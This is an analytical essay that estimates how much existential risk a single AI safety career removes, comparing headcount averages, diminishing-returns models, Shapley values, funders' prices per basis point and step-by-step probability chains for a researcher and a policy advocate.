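The last two columns of the table differ by a factor of six or more and are easy to confuse. Jordan Taylor originally confused the two quantities in a 2022 table that calculates the value of an AI safety career under different opinions about AI and the future.

Taylor considered cases in which AI would be misaligned by default, meaning that without special effort its goals would conflict with people's. In the scenarios where safety work plausibly matters, Taylor gave the research community a 10% chance of averting disaster and divided that by the expected number of researchers. Suppose, using numbers that are not Taylor's, that AI has a 20% chance of being misaligned by default and the field has 1,000 people. Each person then accounts for 0.2 × 0.1 / 1,000, or 20 microdooms. Taylor found that the work seems tremendously valuable unless a person confidently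 holds a rather specific set of beliefs: that the field will be well staffed, that its research is very unlikely to help, and that humanity will probably go extinct soon anyway.

The figures are for a random researcher. Taylor knew that a small minority may do most of the important work, but reasoned that people who haven't yet entered the field don't know whether they will be in that minority, so they should expect the average contribution rather than the median. This correctly accounts for differences in talent, but not for the fact that newcomers join a field in which other people have already taken up the most promising problems.

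A commenter below the table objected that 500 researchers are surely much more than half as likely to avert disaster as 1,000. If so, the second 500 add less than the first 500, and the next person to join adds less than the average researcher.

Taylor accepted the point and added a correction to the spreadsheet, in which each successive researcher contributes a little less than the one before. The user sets the rate of decline by judging how much of the field's effect would disappear if it were half the size. If that fraction is *h*, the second half of the field contributes *q* = *h*/(1 − *h*) times as much as the first half, and a newcomer's effect as a fraction of the average is

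2 ln(1/q) × q² / (1 − q²).

If halving the field would lose a third of its effect, a newcomer's effect is 0.46 times the average, or about 9 microdooms when the average is 20. If halving the field would lose only a fifth of its effect, the factor is 0.18, and the newcomer's effect is fewer than 4 microdooms.

Another reader doubted that returns follow a smooth curve. A researcher a hundred times better than everyone else might fail alone, while an organisation built around that person succeeds. Returns would then rise with each recruit until the team was complete, and a newcomer could be worth more than the average member. This could well be true of a single project missing one crucial person. It seems less likely for a field of thousands of people in more than a hundred organisations, where many teams are already complete.

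Taylor's most optimistic column also assumed that the field would have as few as 100 people over the next 20 years. Someone pointed out that the field was already larger than that, and Taylor agreed that 100 may be unreasonable even as a lower bound. Dividing the field's effect by 100 people when the true number is 1,000 makes each person look ten times as effective as they are.

### A fixed cut for every doubling of effort

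The commenter who objected to the averages suggested assuming instead that each doubling of the field's cumulative effort, adjusted for quality, lowers the remaining risk by a fixed percentage. They thought 5 to 10% per doubling would give results slightly smaller than Taylor's.

Take a 20% risk and a field of 3,000 people. Another 3,000 people who put in as much work of the same quality would double the cumulative effort. At 5% per doubling they would lower the risk from 20% to 19%, and at 10% they would lower it to 18%. Spread over the 3,000 newcomers, that is 3.3 or 6.7 microdooms each. The first to arrive are worth somewhat more than the last. In general, someone who adds a small fraction *s* to the total effort lowers a risk *r* by about

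0.074 × r × s at 5% per doubling, or 0.152 × r × s at 10%.

The two constants are −ln 0.95 / ln 2 and −ln 0.90 / ln 2. If the next person puts in as much effort as the average of the existing 3,000, *s* is 1/3,000 and the result is 4.9 or 10 microdooms.

Measuring a person's share in years of work instead of by headcount can give a misleadingly large number. If the 3,000 people have worked for five years each, the field has put in 15,000 person-years. A graduate who plans to work for 40 years could compare those 40 years with the 15,000 and get 39 microdooms, using the 5% rate. But this leaves out the work the other 3,000 will do during the graduate's career. If the field stays the same size for those 40 years, the total reaches 135,000 person-years, and the graduate's share of the effect falls to 4.4 microdooms. If the danger arrives much sooner, the total will be smaller, but the graduate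 will also have worked for fewer than 40 years.

The Pennsylvania student's calculator in *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* uses the 5% rate. The student expects a new graduate to have less than four years before AI takes over the work, and to be less productive than an experienced researcher, so the graduate contributes 1.7 of the field's roughly 15,000 quality-adjusted years. With a 20% risk, the formula above gives 1.7 microdooms. The student lowers this to about 0.5 to account for the chance that someone equally good would have taken the job.

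Running the rule backwards is one way to check whether 5% and 10% are believable. A field of 3,000 people is between 11 and 12 doublings away from a field of one. If every doubling removed 5% of the remaining risk and the risk is now 20%, it would have been about 36% with almost no safety work. At 10% per doubling it would have been 68%, so the field would already have removed nearly 50 percentage points. That is a lot to credit to a few thousand people, most of whom arrived recently. The commenter proposed the rule only "over some range" of effort, so it needn't hold all the way back to the first researcher, but someone who uses 10% for the next doubling should have a reason why the earlier ones did less.

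The student found no measurements to support either rate. They wrote that the entire field might reduce the risk by 0.03 percentage points or by 3, depending on which rate someone chooses.

### Guessing the field's effect directly

One can also skip the curve and guess what the field has achieved so far. Nuño Sempere (2026) does this for AI safety in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, as one step in a longer calculation about grants. Sempere prefers this to modelling one researcher, because that would mean multiplying the chance that the person's line of research is sound by the chance that it prevents catastrophe, and the second number is too small to picture.

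Sempere estimates that the AI safety community has reduced existential risk by between 0.01% and 2%, and that it has between 300 and 10,000 members. Treating the effect as an absolute cut, the extremes per person are

- 0.0001 / 10,000, or 0.01 microdooms, if the effect is smallest and the field largest;
- 0.02 / 300, or 67 microdooms, if the effect is largest and the field smallest.

The two ends of the range differ by a factor of more than 6,000. The central estimate, midway between them on a logarithmic scale, is that a field of about 1,700 people has reduced the risk by 0.14 percentage points, or 0.8 microdooms per person. By that estimate, the entire AI safety community has achieved only slightly more than the 0.1 points that some people attribute to a single career.

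Sempere's reasons for the range are brief. The effect must be above 0.01% because it isn't completely insignificant, and 2% seems a reasonable upper bound because Sempere feels sure that the effect is below 5%. The upper limit on headcount allows for people whose research applies to AI safety although they don't call it that. SoGive, the charity evaluator that commissioned the work, suspects in an added note that the field's effect could be larger than Sempere estimates and the field smaller, both of which would raise the effect per person. Sempere counts only the good the field has done, while acknowledging that its overall effect might be negative.

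The estimate covers an average of three to seven years' past work per person, which is only part of a career. Extending five years to 40 at the same rate would raise the central estimate from 0.8 microdooms to about 6.5. Even the most favourable figure, 67, would rise only to about 530, or just over half of 0.1 percentage points. Reaching 530 requires combining the top of one range with the bottom of another, multiplying the years worked by eight, and assuming no diminishing returns in later years.

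The forum post that counts about 2,000 people makes a similar division, but of the field's future effect. Its main estimate gives the field a 50% chance of reducing risk by 5%, divided among 2,500 researchers to allow for growth. The post's arithmetic treats the 5% as an absolute cut, so each researcher's share is 0.5 × 0.05 / 2,500, or 10 microdooms. If the 5% were a relative cut in a 20% risk, the share would be 2 microdooms. For a deliberate underestimate, *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* uses a 1% chance of a 1% reduction and 10,000 researchers, which gives 0.01 microdooms, the same as Sempere's lowest figure.

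### Do the claims add up?

Adding up individual effects across a field exposes many exaggerated claims. If 3,000 people each reduced existential risk by 0.1 percentage points, and their effects simply added together, the total reduction would be 300 percentage points. But a risk can't fall by more than its baseline, which is at most 100%.

The removable part of the risk sets a tighter limit. If the field can remove 10 percentage points, at most 100 people can remove 0.1 points each, and only if the other 2,900 contribute nothing. Split evenly, the 10 points come to 33 microdooms per person. Under Sempere's upper bound of 2 points, at most 20 people can remove 0.1 points each. The figure of 3,000 covers only the people in the field at one time, so over a century many more careers would have to share the same 10 points.

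The test applies to averages, so it doesn't show that any particular person falls short of 0.1 points. But if a field of 3,000 people reduces risk by 10 points, someone who claims a 0.1-point reduction is claiming to be about 30 times as effective as the average member.

With diminishing returns, the effects of individual people add up to less than the field's total effect. In the logarithmic model, a field of 3,000 has reduced the risk by 13.9 percentage points, but losing any one member would raise it by only about 5.8 microdooms. Multiplied by 3,000, that is 1.7 points. The other 12 points are the group's joint effect, in the sense that many people would have to leave before the risk rose by that much.

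### When everyone is indispensable

Counterfactual effects can also add up to more than the total effect. Suppose a treaty would lower existential risk by one percentage point, and it needs a scientist to work out how inspectors could verify it, a diplomat to negotiate it and a senator to get it ratified. If nobody could replace any of them, the treaty needs all three to succeed. Each can then correctly say that the risk is one point lower because of them, so their claims add up to three points even though the risk fell by only one.

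This happens with ordinary charity too. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* describes a hypothetical donor, Victoria, who hears about effective altruism from Giving What We Can, a group that encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity. She then gives $1 million to charities she found only because Animal Charity Evaluators recommended them. The donation depended on Victoria and both organisations, so each of the three could claim the full $1 million, and adding up their claims would give $3 million.

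So the adding-up test can't by itself refute a claim about counterfactual effects. It does show how much people would have to depend on one another. Imagine all the possible worlds in which the field prevents a catastrophe, and in each of them count the people whose absence would have let it happen. If nobody's work makes matters worse, the sum of everyone's counterfactual effects equals the field's total effect multiplied by the average of that count:

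sum of individual effects = field's effect × average number of indispensable people.

A field of 3,000 people might reduce existential risk by 10 percentage points. For its members to average 0.1 points each, there would have to be an average of 30 people who were each necessary to the field's success whenever it prevented a catastrophe. If the field reduced the risk by only 2 points, that average would have to be 150.

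It seems possible that a handful of people could each be indispensable. For example, one person makes a discovery, another persuades a company to use it, and a manager gives them the time. It is harder to accept that thirty people are each indispensable, because most people in a large field have colleagues who could have done their job, if a little later or less well. Substitutes can also make individual effects add up to less than the field's whole effect. If two researchers would each have found the same fix without the other, neither has any counterfactual effect, although the fix may have saved everyone.

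Double counting can lead to worse decisions as well as flattering reports. In *Counterfactual credit assignment*, Alice and Bob can each press a red or a green button. If both press red, they save three chickens in total. Anyone who presses green saves two chickens, whatever the other person does. Alice is almost sure that Bob will press red, so she compares three chickens with two and presses red. Bob sees this and presses red for the same reason. They save three chickens, but they could have saved four by both pressing green.

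Alice and Bob have each judged their own choice correctly. With Bob set on red, Alice saves more chickens by joining him. If they made a mistake, it was choosing separately when they could have agreed on a plan. The same could happen if every new graduate joined the project that looked best given what everybody else was doing, and nobody asked whether the whole group should be doing something else.

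### Sharing the credit with Shapley values

The Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory, divides credit among contributors so that their shares always add up to the total. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, recommends it for judging charitable work because the usual approach, comparing the world with and without someone, gives odd results when several people are involved.

To find a person's Shapley value, imagine that the members of the group join one at a time, note how much the total rises when this person joins, and average that over every possible order. In symbols, if *v*(*S*) is what a set *S* of people would achieve by themselves, person *i* in a group of *n* gets

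φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set *S* that doesn't include *i*, and |*S*| is the number of people in it.

In the treaty example, the risk falls only when the last of the three people joins. Each person comes last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a third of a percentage point, and the shares add up to the one point they achieved together.

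The result is less obvious when some people have substitutes. Suppose that only Ana can discover a safety technique, that either Ben or Carla could put it into practice, and that a working technique would lower the risk by 0.6 percentage points. Without Ana the risk doesn't fall, so her counterfactual effect is the full 0.6 points. Ben's is zero, since Carla would have done the job without him, and Carla's is zero for the same reason. The Shapley value averages each person's contribution over the six orders in which the three could join. Ana completes the technique whenever at least one of the others has joined before her, which happens in four of the orders, so she gets 0.4 points. Ben completes it only in the order Ana, Ben, Carla, so he gets 0.1 points. Carla also gets 0.1, since she completes it only in the order Ana, Carla, Ben.

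The shares seem fair, but they don't help Ben choose a career. If Carla is certain to take the job, Ben would achieve nothing by taking it first, whatever share of the credit he later received. He should look for a problem where nobody else would do the work in his place. A person choosing a career who can't change what others will do needs to know the counterfactual effect. Shapley values are more useful to a funder that wants to reward past work without paying for the same result three times, or to a community deciding together how to divide its people among problems.

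These values also can't be measured here. Even Ana, Ben and Carla can form eight groups, counting the empty one, and for 3,000 people the number of possible groups has more than 900 digits. Sempere points out in the later essay on funding that finding the values by experiment would mean running many different versions of the world. As a rough substitute, Sempere reduces an estimate of someone's impact in proportion to the number of other people or further steps that the result depends on.

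If everyone in a field were interchangeable, calculating each person's Shapley value would need no experiment. The forum's reference entry on *Shapley values* lists two relevant properties: the values add up to the total, and people who contribute the same amount get the same credit. Each person's value would therefore be the field's effect divided by the number of people, which is the average that Taylor first calculated. In Jurkovic's model with 3,000 people, this fair share of the credit is 46 microdooms, while a newcomer deciding whether to join should expect to add about 6.

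## What does the price of risk reduction imply for one career?

Another way to roughly estimate how much risk a career removes is to divide the career's cost by the price a funder would pay for one basis point of risk reduction. This method doesn't require guessing how many people work in the field, but it does require a believable price, and published prices range from a few million dollars per basis point to many trillions.

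### Linch's question

In November 2021 Linch asked on the Effective Altruism Forum how much the movement should pay to reduce existential risk by 0.01 percentage points (one basis point). At $100 million per basis point, Linch would fund any project whose estimate held up well. At $300 million, Linch leaned towards funding the ones that couldn't wait. At $1 billion, Linch leaned weakly against funding, but would pay for research and small early grants in case more money arrived later. Linch would not fund projects that cost far more than $10 billion per basis point.

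Linch got the $100 million by working backwards from a single project, which Linch declined to name and which people had recently come to see as worth funding. The higher figures allow for the chance that Linch was too optimistic about the project and that more money might arrive later. In September 2022 Linch added a warning that the numbers were "relatively off-the-cuff and very not robust", and that there were more reasons to think the true cost was higher than to think it was lower.

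Suppose a person works for 40 years at a total cost of $150,000 a year, which comes to $6 million over the career. A basis point is 100 microdooms, so Linch's range of $100 million to $1 billion per basis point is $1 million to $10 million per microdoom. At that price, $6 million pays for a reduction of 0.6 to 6 microdooms. A reduction of 0.1 percentage points, or ten basis points, costs $1 billion to $10 billion, which is the cost of about 167 to 1,667 such careers.

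The top of that range is close to the 5.8 microdooms that the logarithmic model gives a newcomer to a field of 3,000 people. Both numbers are too uncertain for their agreement to mean much.

Linch also worried that other people would build on the guess, and some did. Sempere mentions an unpublished document by Thomas Kwa that derives prices by working back from Linch's. Grilo (2022), in *How much donations are needed to neutralise the annual x-risk footprint*, uses a price of about $460 million per basis point to calculate that a $1 donation to the Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly supports AI safety work, would cancel the average person's share of a year's existential risk. A commenter under *Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model*, a forum post about a calculator for comparing charities, uses the same figure and says it is the median of the thresholds they had collected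 from others. A cluster of prices around a few hundred million dollars may therefore reflect only a few independent opinions.

### The .01% Fund

*.01% Fund* (Linch, 2022) proposed a fund based on the same prices. It would give between $30,000 and $10 million to start projects that could each lower existential risk by more than 0.01 percentage points, and successful projects would move on to bigger funders. Linch hoped that a clear target would make people more ambitious and force them to put numbers on their plans. Six months later, Linch had no real plans to launch the fund.

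The proposal's figure of $100 million to $1 billion was meant to include "reasonable models of human capital", so a project's cost covers the value of people's time as well as their pay. A project also only had to reach the target "assuming everything goes well". If a project would reduce risk by one basis point if it succeeded, but has a one-in-ten chance of succeeding, the expected reduction is a tenth of a basis point, and the cost per expected basis point is ten times as high as it first seemed.

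A reader asked Linch to list some existing projects and say how much each had lowered the risk. Linch had no model for estimating this for any existing project, and suggested rough calculations for large future engineering projects instead. So the price range isn't based on how much past projects spent and how far they lowered the risk.

Another reader pointed out that at $1 billion per basis point, $100 billion would remove only one percentage point, and the whole movement probably didn't have that much. Linch replied that the first $10 billion might buy very good projects and the next billion much worse ones. Any single price holds only for a certain amount of spending. (A third reader thought one point for $100 billion was a bargain. At that rate, averting certain extinction would cost $10 trillion, less than a fifth of a year's world output.)

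### Three questions with three different prices

Sempere thinks much of the confusion about these prices comes from mixing up three questions: what safety is worth, what would beat spending on global health, and what a funder can buy. For example, Sempere once estimated that good headphones were worth between $6,000 and $100,000 in better mental health and extra work, but paying $6,000 for a pair would still be a mistake because excellent ones cost less than $500.

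Jones addresses the first question in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*. US policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. Avoiding a basis point of risk is therefore worth $1,000 per person, or around $340 billion across the US population. Dividing a $6 million career by $340 billion gives 0.002 microdooms, but this is meaningless as an estimate of the career's effect, because it would fall whenever people valued their lives more.

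One reply to Linch compared reducing extinction risk with global health, where the best charities save a life for roughly $5,000. With 7 billion people alive, reducing extinction risk by a basis point saves 700,000 lives in expectation, so doing it for less than $3.5 billion would be more cost-effective than giving to those charities. Sempere's own answer at the time was more than $70 billion, because it also counted future generations, at a discount.

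In Wiblin and Harris (2021), *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, estimates a cost of $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point of risk reduction. The estimate was for research to speed up the response to new pathogens, and Cotra considered it conservative. Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether it could spend far more on protecting the long-term future and still do better than it would on global health. It already believed that work on AI risk was more cost-effective than this, so $20 billion would be far too pessimistic as an estimate of what an AI safety researcher achieves per dollar. With 8 billion people alive, $20 billion per basis point comes to $25,000 per life, five times the usual $5,000 for global health, so spending at that rate isn't clearly better than global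 health unless future people count.

Rethink Priorities, the research organisation behind the calculator, made a similar comparison in 2023 with the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for bed nets. It counted only people living in the next 120 to 180 years. A project that removes more than 1.5 basis points of risk per billion dollars, or one basis point for every $670 million, would be at least ten times as cost-effective as the bed nets. A $6 million career would meet that threshold by removing 0.9 microdooms. This figure is a target, not an estimate of what a typical career achieves.

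Someone who wants to know how much risk one career removes needs an answer to the third question.

### Prices borrowed from asteroids and the climate

AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* (2016) tries to work from real budgets, and puts the cost of cutting the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points at between $1.1 billion and $3.5 trillion a year. The research group was ultimately interested in superintelligent AI, but it scaled up the costs for asteroids and climate change because it had better data on them.

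Watching for dangerous asteroids and testing a way to deflect them would cost about $250 million a year. AI Impacts assumed that this would halve the extinction risk from asteroids, which is under one in a million for the whole period from 2015 to 2100. At that rate, reducing extinction risk by a full basis point would cost $58 billion a year. This figure is hypothetical because the total risk from asteroids is less than a basis point.

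For climate change, the group started from a very rough estimate of a 0.01% chance of a catastrophe with "infinite impact", a category close to extinction. The top of the range assumes cutting emissions enough to remove most of that chance, which would cost trillions of dollars a year. The bottom assumes geoengineering, or deliberately cooling the planet, which would cost perhaps $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

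The payments would continue every year until 2100. With no discount for later payments, even the cheapest option would cost about $95 billion per basis point over those 86 years. At that price, a $6 million career buys 0.006 microdooms. But these budgets also pay for preventing much smaller disasters, and they cover complete solutions, including the last and least productive dollars. AI Impacts points out that a little extra money could do far more for a neglected risk, as AI was in 2016. The estimate is a poor guide to what an AI safety researcher can do, though it suggests that a basis point of protection from asteroids would be very expensive.

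### Sempere's thresholds

In July 2026, Sempere published three thresholds to help a funder decide which projects to support. Most of the work behind them is several years older.

The most demanding figure is about $5.4 million per basis point. Sempere reasons that the people trying to reduce existential risk would have done well if they spent all their money and the risk fell to zero. They had perhaps $3 billion to $15 billion, and the risk was perhaps 7% to 30%. Dividing the money by the risk gives the average price they could afford. This doesn't show that any project can reduce risk at that price. Sempere only advises funding such a project eagerly if one turns up.

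Sempere also sets a ceiling of about $3 billion per basis point of risk reduction. The figure comes from imagining a "mega Manhattan project" that employs 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years, at $20,000 to $200,000 each per year, and reduces the risk from 100% to zero. Sempere would reject any project that costs more per basis point, because it would be less cost-effective than the imaginary one.

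The middle threshold is the only one of the three based on an estimate of what past spending has achieved. It is the AI safety field's past costs, at $70,000 to $150,000 per person per year, divided by Sempere's guess at the field's total effect. The median is $26.7 million per basis point. At that price, a $6 million career reduces risk by about 22 microdooms, and a reduction of 0.1 percentage points costs $267 million, or about 45 such careers.

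The headcount calculation used the same inputs but gave only 6.5 microdooms for 40 years of work. Part of the gap arises because $150,000 a year is at the top of Sempere's range of costs, so $6 million pays for more than one average career. The rest probably comes from the shape of the probability distribution, since the headcount calculation took the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale.

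The gap between the median price and the mean, about $94 billion per basis point, is much bigger. The mean is so high because in a few simulated cases the field achieves almost nothing, which makes the price per basis point enormous. Expected reduction is an average of effects, so the right quantity to average is basis points per dollar. Sempere's model gives an average of 0.136 basis points per million dollars, so $6 million buys 81 microdooms. Using the mean price instead would give 0.006 microdooms.

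The 81 microdooms are about a twelfth of 0.1 percentage points, and even that is a high estimate for a newcomer, because it is based on the average dollar spent in the field and leaves out any harm the field has done. In the logarithmic model with 3,000 people, the next person adds about an eighth as much as the average member, which would reduce the 81 microdooms to 10. However, Sempere argues that a selective training programme such as MATS, which supports promising AI safety researchers, probably does at least as well as the field's average.

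### A slip in division

Sempere also cites Rethink Priorities' calculator, whose default settings for a very large AI safety project give a 0.6% reduction in existential risk for $8 billion to $20 billion. Sempere converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point.

The conversion is wrong. A reduction of 0.6 percentage points is 60 basis points, so the price is $133 million to $333 million per basis point, 83 times Sempere's figures. At his figures, $8 billion to $20 billion would remove 50 percentage points of risk. Two misplaced decimal places would explain most of the error. At the corrected prices, it takes more than 200 ordinary careers to fund a reduction of 0.1 percentage points, rather than the three it would take at $1.6 million per basis point.

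Even the corrected price deserves little weight. A Rethink Priorities team member, replying to comments on *Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model*, advised readers to put "very little trust" in the calculator's defaults because the team had trouble agreeing on them. The team intended the calculator mainly to show how people's assumptions affect the results.

The table converts the main prices into careers.

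| Price | Per basis point | What $6 million buys (microdooms) | Cost of 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, cheapest case, total to 2100 | $95 billion | 0.006 | $950 billion |
| Sempere, ceiling | $3 billion | 0.2 | $30 billion |
| Linch, upper end | $1 billion | 0.6 | $10 billion |
| Grilo | $460 million | 1.3 | $4.6 billion |
| Rethink Priorities, defaults, corrected | $133–333 million | 1.8–4.5 | $1.3–3.3 billion |
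| Linch, lower end | $100 million | 6 | $1 billion |
| Sempere, AI safety, median | $26.7 million | 22 | $267 million |
| Sempere, most demanding | $5.4 million | 111 | $54 million |

Even at the lowest price, which nobody has shown to be available, $6 million buys only a ninth of 0.1 percentage points.

### When is labour worth more than it costs?

All these conversions value a career at what it costs. A person's work can be worth far more than that, or far less.

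Suppose a funder with a fixed budget pays a researcher $6 million over a career. If the researcher had gone into another profession, the funder would have spent the money on something else. If that alternative would have removed just as much risk, the researcher's work is worth exactly its cost, and the researcher has made no counterfactual difference. If the work would have cost $10 million to get any other way, the researcher has added $4 million of value, which is 0.4 to 4 microdooms at Linch's prices.

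Someone who accepts low pay contributes in the same way. A person who does work worth $150,000 a year for $70,000 in effect donates $80,000 a year, or $3.2 million over 40 years. At Linch's prices, that donation buys 0.3 to 3 microdooms.

The gap between value and cost can be much larger when money is plentiful and suitable people are scarce. Participants in the discussion under Linch's question disagreed about which was scarcer. Linch had recently come to believe that the movement was shorter of money than of talent, while another thought it had plenty of money and was held back by other problems.

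The Rethink Priorities team had a more basic doubt about how much money can do. When a reader complained that $8 billion ought to buy more than a 3% chance of success, a team member replied that if the technical problems are too hard, no amount of money will solve them, and if they are easy, the extra money probably isn't needed. Even if the difficulty is somewhere in between, someone still has to persuade companies and governments to adopt the solutions. They added that a billionaire with no links to AI might struggle to find expertise and support that insiders or the federal government could get more easily. On this view, a person with the right idea or connections could do something that a funder can't just buy.

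If a $6 million career cut existential risk by 0.1 percentage points, the work would be worth $1 billion to $10 billion at Linch's prices, or $25 million to $250 million a year. At Sempere's median price, it would be worth $6.7 million a year, about 45 times its cost. Someone who believes a particular researcher will reduce risk by this much should want a funder to give up that amount in other grants every year rather than lose the researcher.

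A few jobs do give one person influence over sums like these. For example, a grantmaker might redirect $1 billion from projects that cost $1 billion per basis point to projects that cost $100 million per basis point. The money would then remove ten basis points of risk instead of one, so the grantmaker would have cut the risk by a further 0.09 percentage points. But this only works if there are enough cheap projects to absorb the billion dollars, the grantmaker can recognise them, and nobody else would have moved the money.

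## What does a step-by-step estimate of one person's work give?

We can estimate one person's effect by breaking the path from their job to a lower existential risk into steps, giving each step a probability, and multiplying the probabilities. This is more direct than using a price per basis point, which can't show whether a particular researcher or campaigner will achieve anything. With ordinary-looking inputs, the result is a few microdooms, though the evidence would justify changing some of the probabilities by a factor of five or more.

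### A researcher and an advocate

The numbers in these two examples are only illustrations.

A researcher works in a team of ten on a technique for keeping advanced AI under control. There is a 10% chance that the approach is sound. If it is, there is a 20% chance that AI developers adopt it, and a 10% chance that nobody else would have found it in time. If it meets all these conditions, it lowers existential risk by 2 percentage points. The researcher does a tenth of the work, so the estimate is

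0.10 × 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.000004, or 4 microdooms.

An advocate is one of 50 staff on a campaign for a law that would lower existential risk by 0.5 points. There is a 5% chance that the campaign decides the outcome, meaning that the law passes with the campaign and would have failed without it. The estimate is

0.005 × 0.05 × 1/50 = 0.000005, or 5 microdooms.

The last factor in each sum is an average share of the work. The researcher's counterfactual effect could be anything from zero, if the other nine would have finished just as soon, to 40 microdooms, if the project would have collapsed. (Neither sum allows for work that makes matters worse.)

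Each estimate also covers only one project, and a career can include several. Ten campaigns like this one would bring the advocate's total to 50 microdooms, but only if ten different laws could each reduce existential risk by half a percentage point. Shulman and Thornley's preferred estimate was that their entire $400 billion package would reduce catastrophic risk, rather than existential risk, by 0.5 percentage points, so laws this good must be rare.

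To reduce risk by 0.1 percentage points with one law, the advocate would need a 20% chance of personally deciding whether it passes, since 0.005 × 0.20 = 0.001. Even someone who ran the whole campaign alone, with the same 5% chance of success, would reach only 250 microdooms, a quarter of that amount.

The researcher has further to go. Each row of this table keeps the changes in the rows above it.

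| Change to the researcher's estimate | Microdooms |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| The researcher does all the work | 40 |
| Nobody else could have found the technique in time | 400 |
| The chance that developers adopt it rises from 20% to 50% | 1,000 |

The last row equals 0.1 percentage points. The approach still has only a 10% chance of being sound, so this researcher will probably fail. The estimate also assumes that nobody else is on the way to the same discovery and that the discovery would reduce existential risk by two percentage points. A few people may have the ability or position to achieve that, but the estimate for an ordinary member of the team is 250 times lower.

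### Would someone else have found it?

The 10% chance that nobody else would have found the technique in time may be too low. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects studies of how often separate researchers arrive at the same result. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a discovery at least once, but their answers about current work imply only about a 2.5% chance of being beaten on any one project. Structural biologists usually register the protein structures they solve before publishing them, which makes overlaps easy to count. Separate teams had worked on the same protein in 2.9% of cases. Rival claims to the same US patent arose in about 0.02% of successful applications.

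Clancy uses these figures to estimate roughly how long an idea might stay undiscovered if the first person dropped it. If someone else has a 2–3% chance of publishing it each year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody has published it after 20 years. Important ideas attract more people, though. The most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If the yearly chance for an important idea is 10%, an assumed figure, the chance that nobody publishes it in 20 years drops to 12%.

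A technique that removed two percentage points of existential risk would certainly be important, and the 12% chance that nobody else finds it within 20 years is close to the 10% in the example. If dangerous AI is five years away, that chance is 59%, and the researcher's estimate rises from 4 microdooms to about 24. Short timelines leave the researcher less time to do the work, but they also make it less likely that someone else does it first. These rates all come from human researchers, however, and AI systems that do research could find missed ideas much sooner.

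Discoveries whose importance becomes clear only afterwards are the most likely to go unmade without their discoverer, because few other people are looking for them. The Cold War provided a partial test of this, since Soviet and American mathematicians worked in some isolation from each other. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When contact became easier, he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. Similarly, a safety researcher with an unfashionable idea may be harder to replace than one who joins the most popular project, although the idea may be unfashionable because it's wrong.

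### When the discovery would only have come later

The researcher's estimate treats a rival discovery as all or nothing, when often the real difference is one of timing. *The impact you might have working on AI safety*, a forum post with an online calculator, models this directly. It compares two uncertain dates: when someone builds an AI that would kill everyone, and when researchers solve the problem of misaligned AI. Humanity survives if the solution comes first. One more researcher brings the solution slightly forward, and the effect on existential risk is the chance that the lethal AI would have arrived in the gap. For a small change this is roughly

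reduction = yearly chance that the lethal AI arrives × years by which the solution comes sooner.

Suppose an organisation is responsible for 2% of the field's progress and one researcher speeds up the organisation's work by 1%. The field then moves 0.02% faster, and over 20 years the solution comes about a day and a half sooner. If the lethal AI has a 1% chance of arriving in any given year around that time, the researcher has reduced the risk by 40 microdooms.

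The post's own result is close to that. It gives 30 microdooms for a researcher who spends a whole career at a medium-sized safety organisation, assuming a 13% chance of doom. The author admits to having no well-informed opinion about the inputs, and adds in a footnote that they should account for the next candidate for the job, who would usually have been only slightly worse.

By the same formula, someone who brings the solution forward by five weeks cuts existential risk by 0.1 percentage points if the yearly risk is 1%. If the yearly risk is 5%, about one week is enough. These figures refer to the complete solution, and finishing one experiment five weeks early brings that forward by five weeks only if everything else was waiting for the experiment.

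### Will developers use it?

The same post has no separate step for adoption, because it counts alignment as solved only when the extra burden of building safe AI is so small that every developer accepts it. The 20% in the researcher's example is no better supported, because there appears to be no study of how often AI developers adopt outside safety research.

The right adoption figure must depend on the kind of research. A technique that also makes a product more reliable could spread quickly, while one that delays a release by six months may never be used. A researcher inside the leading company may only have to persuade a manager. Even with perfect access to developers, raising adoption to 100% in the original example gives 20 microdooms, only five times the original result.

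Laws can also make developers adopt a practice they would have skipped. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, covers laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting at companies that build the most powerful models. The Illinois bill also requires outside audits from 2028, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). Someone who invents a better way to audit models may therefore find demand for it, but these laws do much less to get safer training methods adopted.

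### How often does advocacy change a law?

About one in ten AI bills in US state legislatures becomes law. FPF's *The State of State AI* (2025) tracked 210 bills that could affect private companies' AI work, and 20 of them passed. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*, using a much wider definition, counts 144 new laws out of 1,208 bills, or 12%. The pace has barely slowed in 2026, with another 109 AI laws by 1 July according to Tech Policy Press' *Where state AI legislation stands half way into 2026* (2026).

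These are rates of passage, but an estimate of an advocate's impact needs the change in the rate. A campaign that raises a bill's chance of passing from 10% to 15% has the 5% chance of deciding the outcome that the example assumes. *The challenges with measuring the impact of lobbying*, by Animal Ask, a group that advises animal charities, examined animal-welfare bills in two Australian parliaments. Every government bill had passed, and every bill from an ordinary member had failed. A campaign for a bill already before those parliaments would probably have changed nothing, even if the bill passed, but persuading the government to introduce a bill might have changed a great deal.

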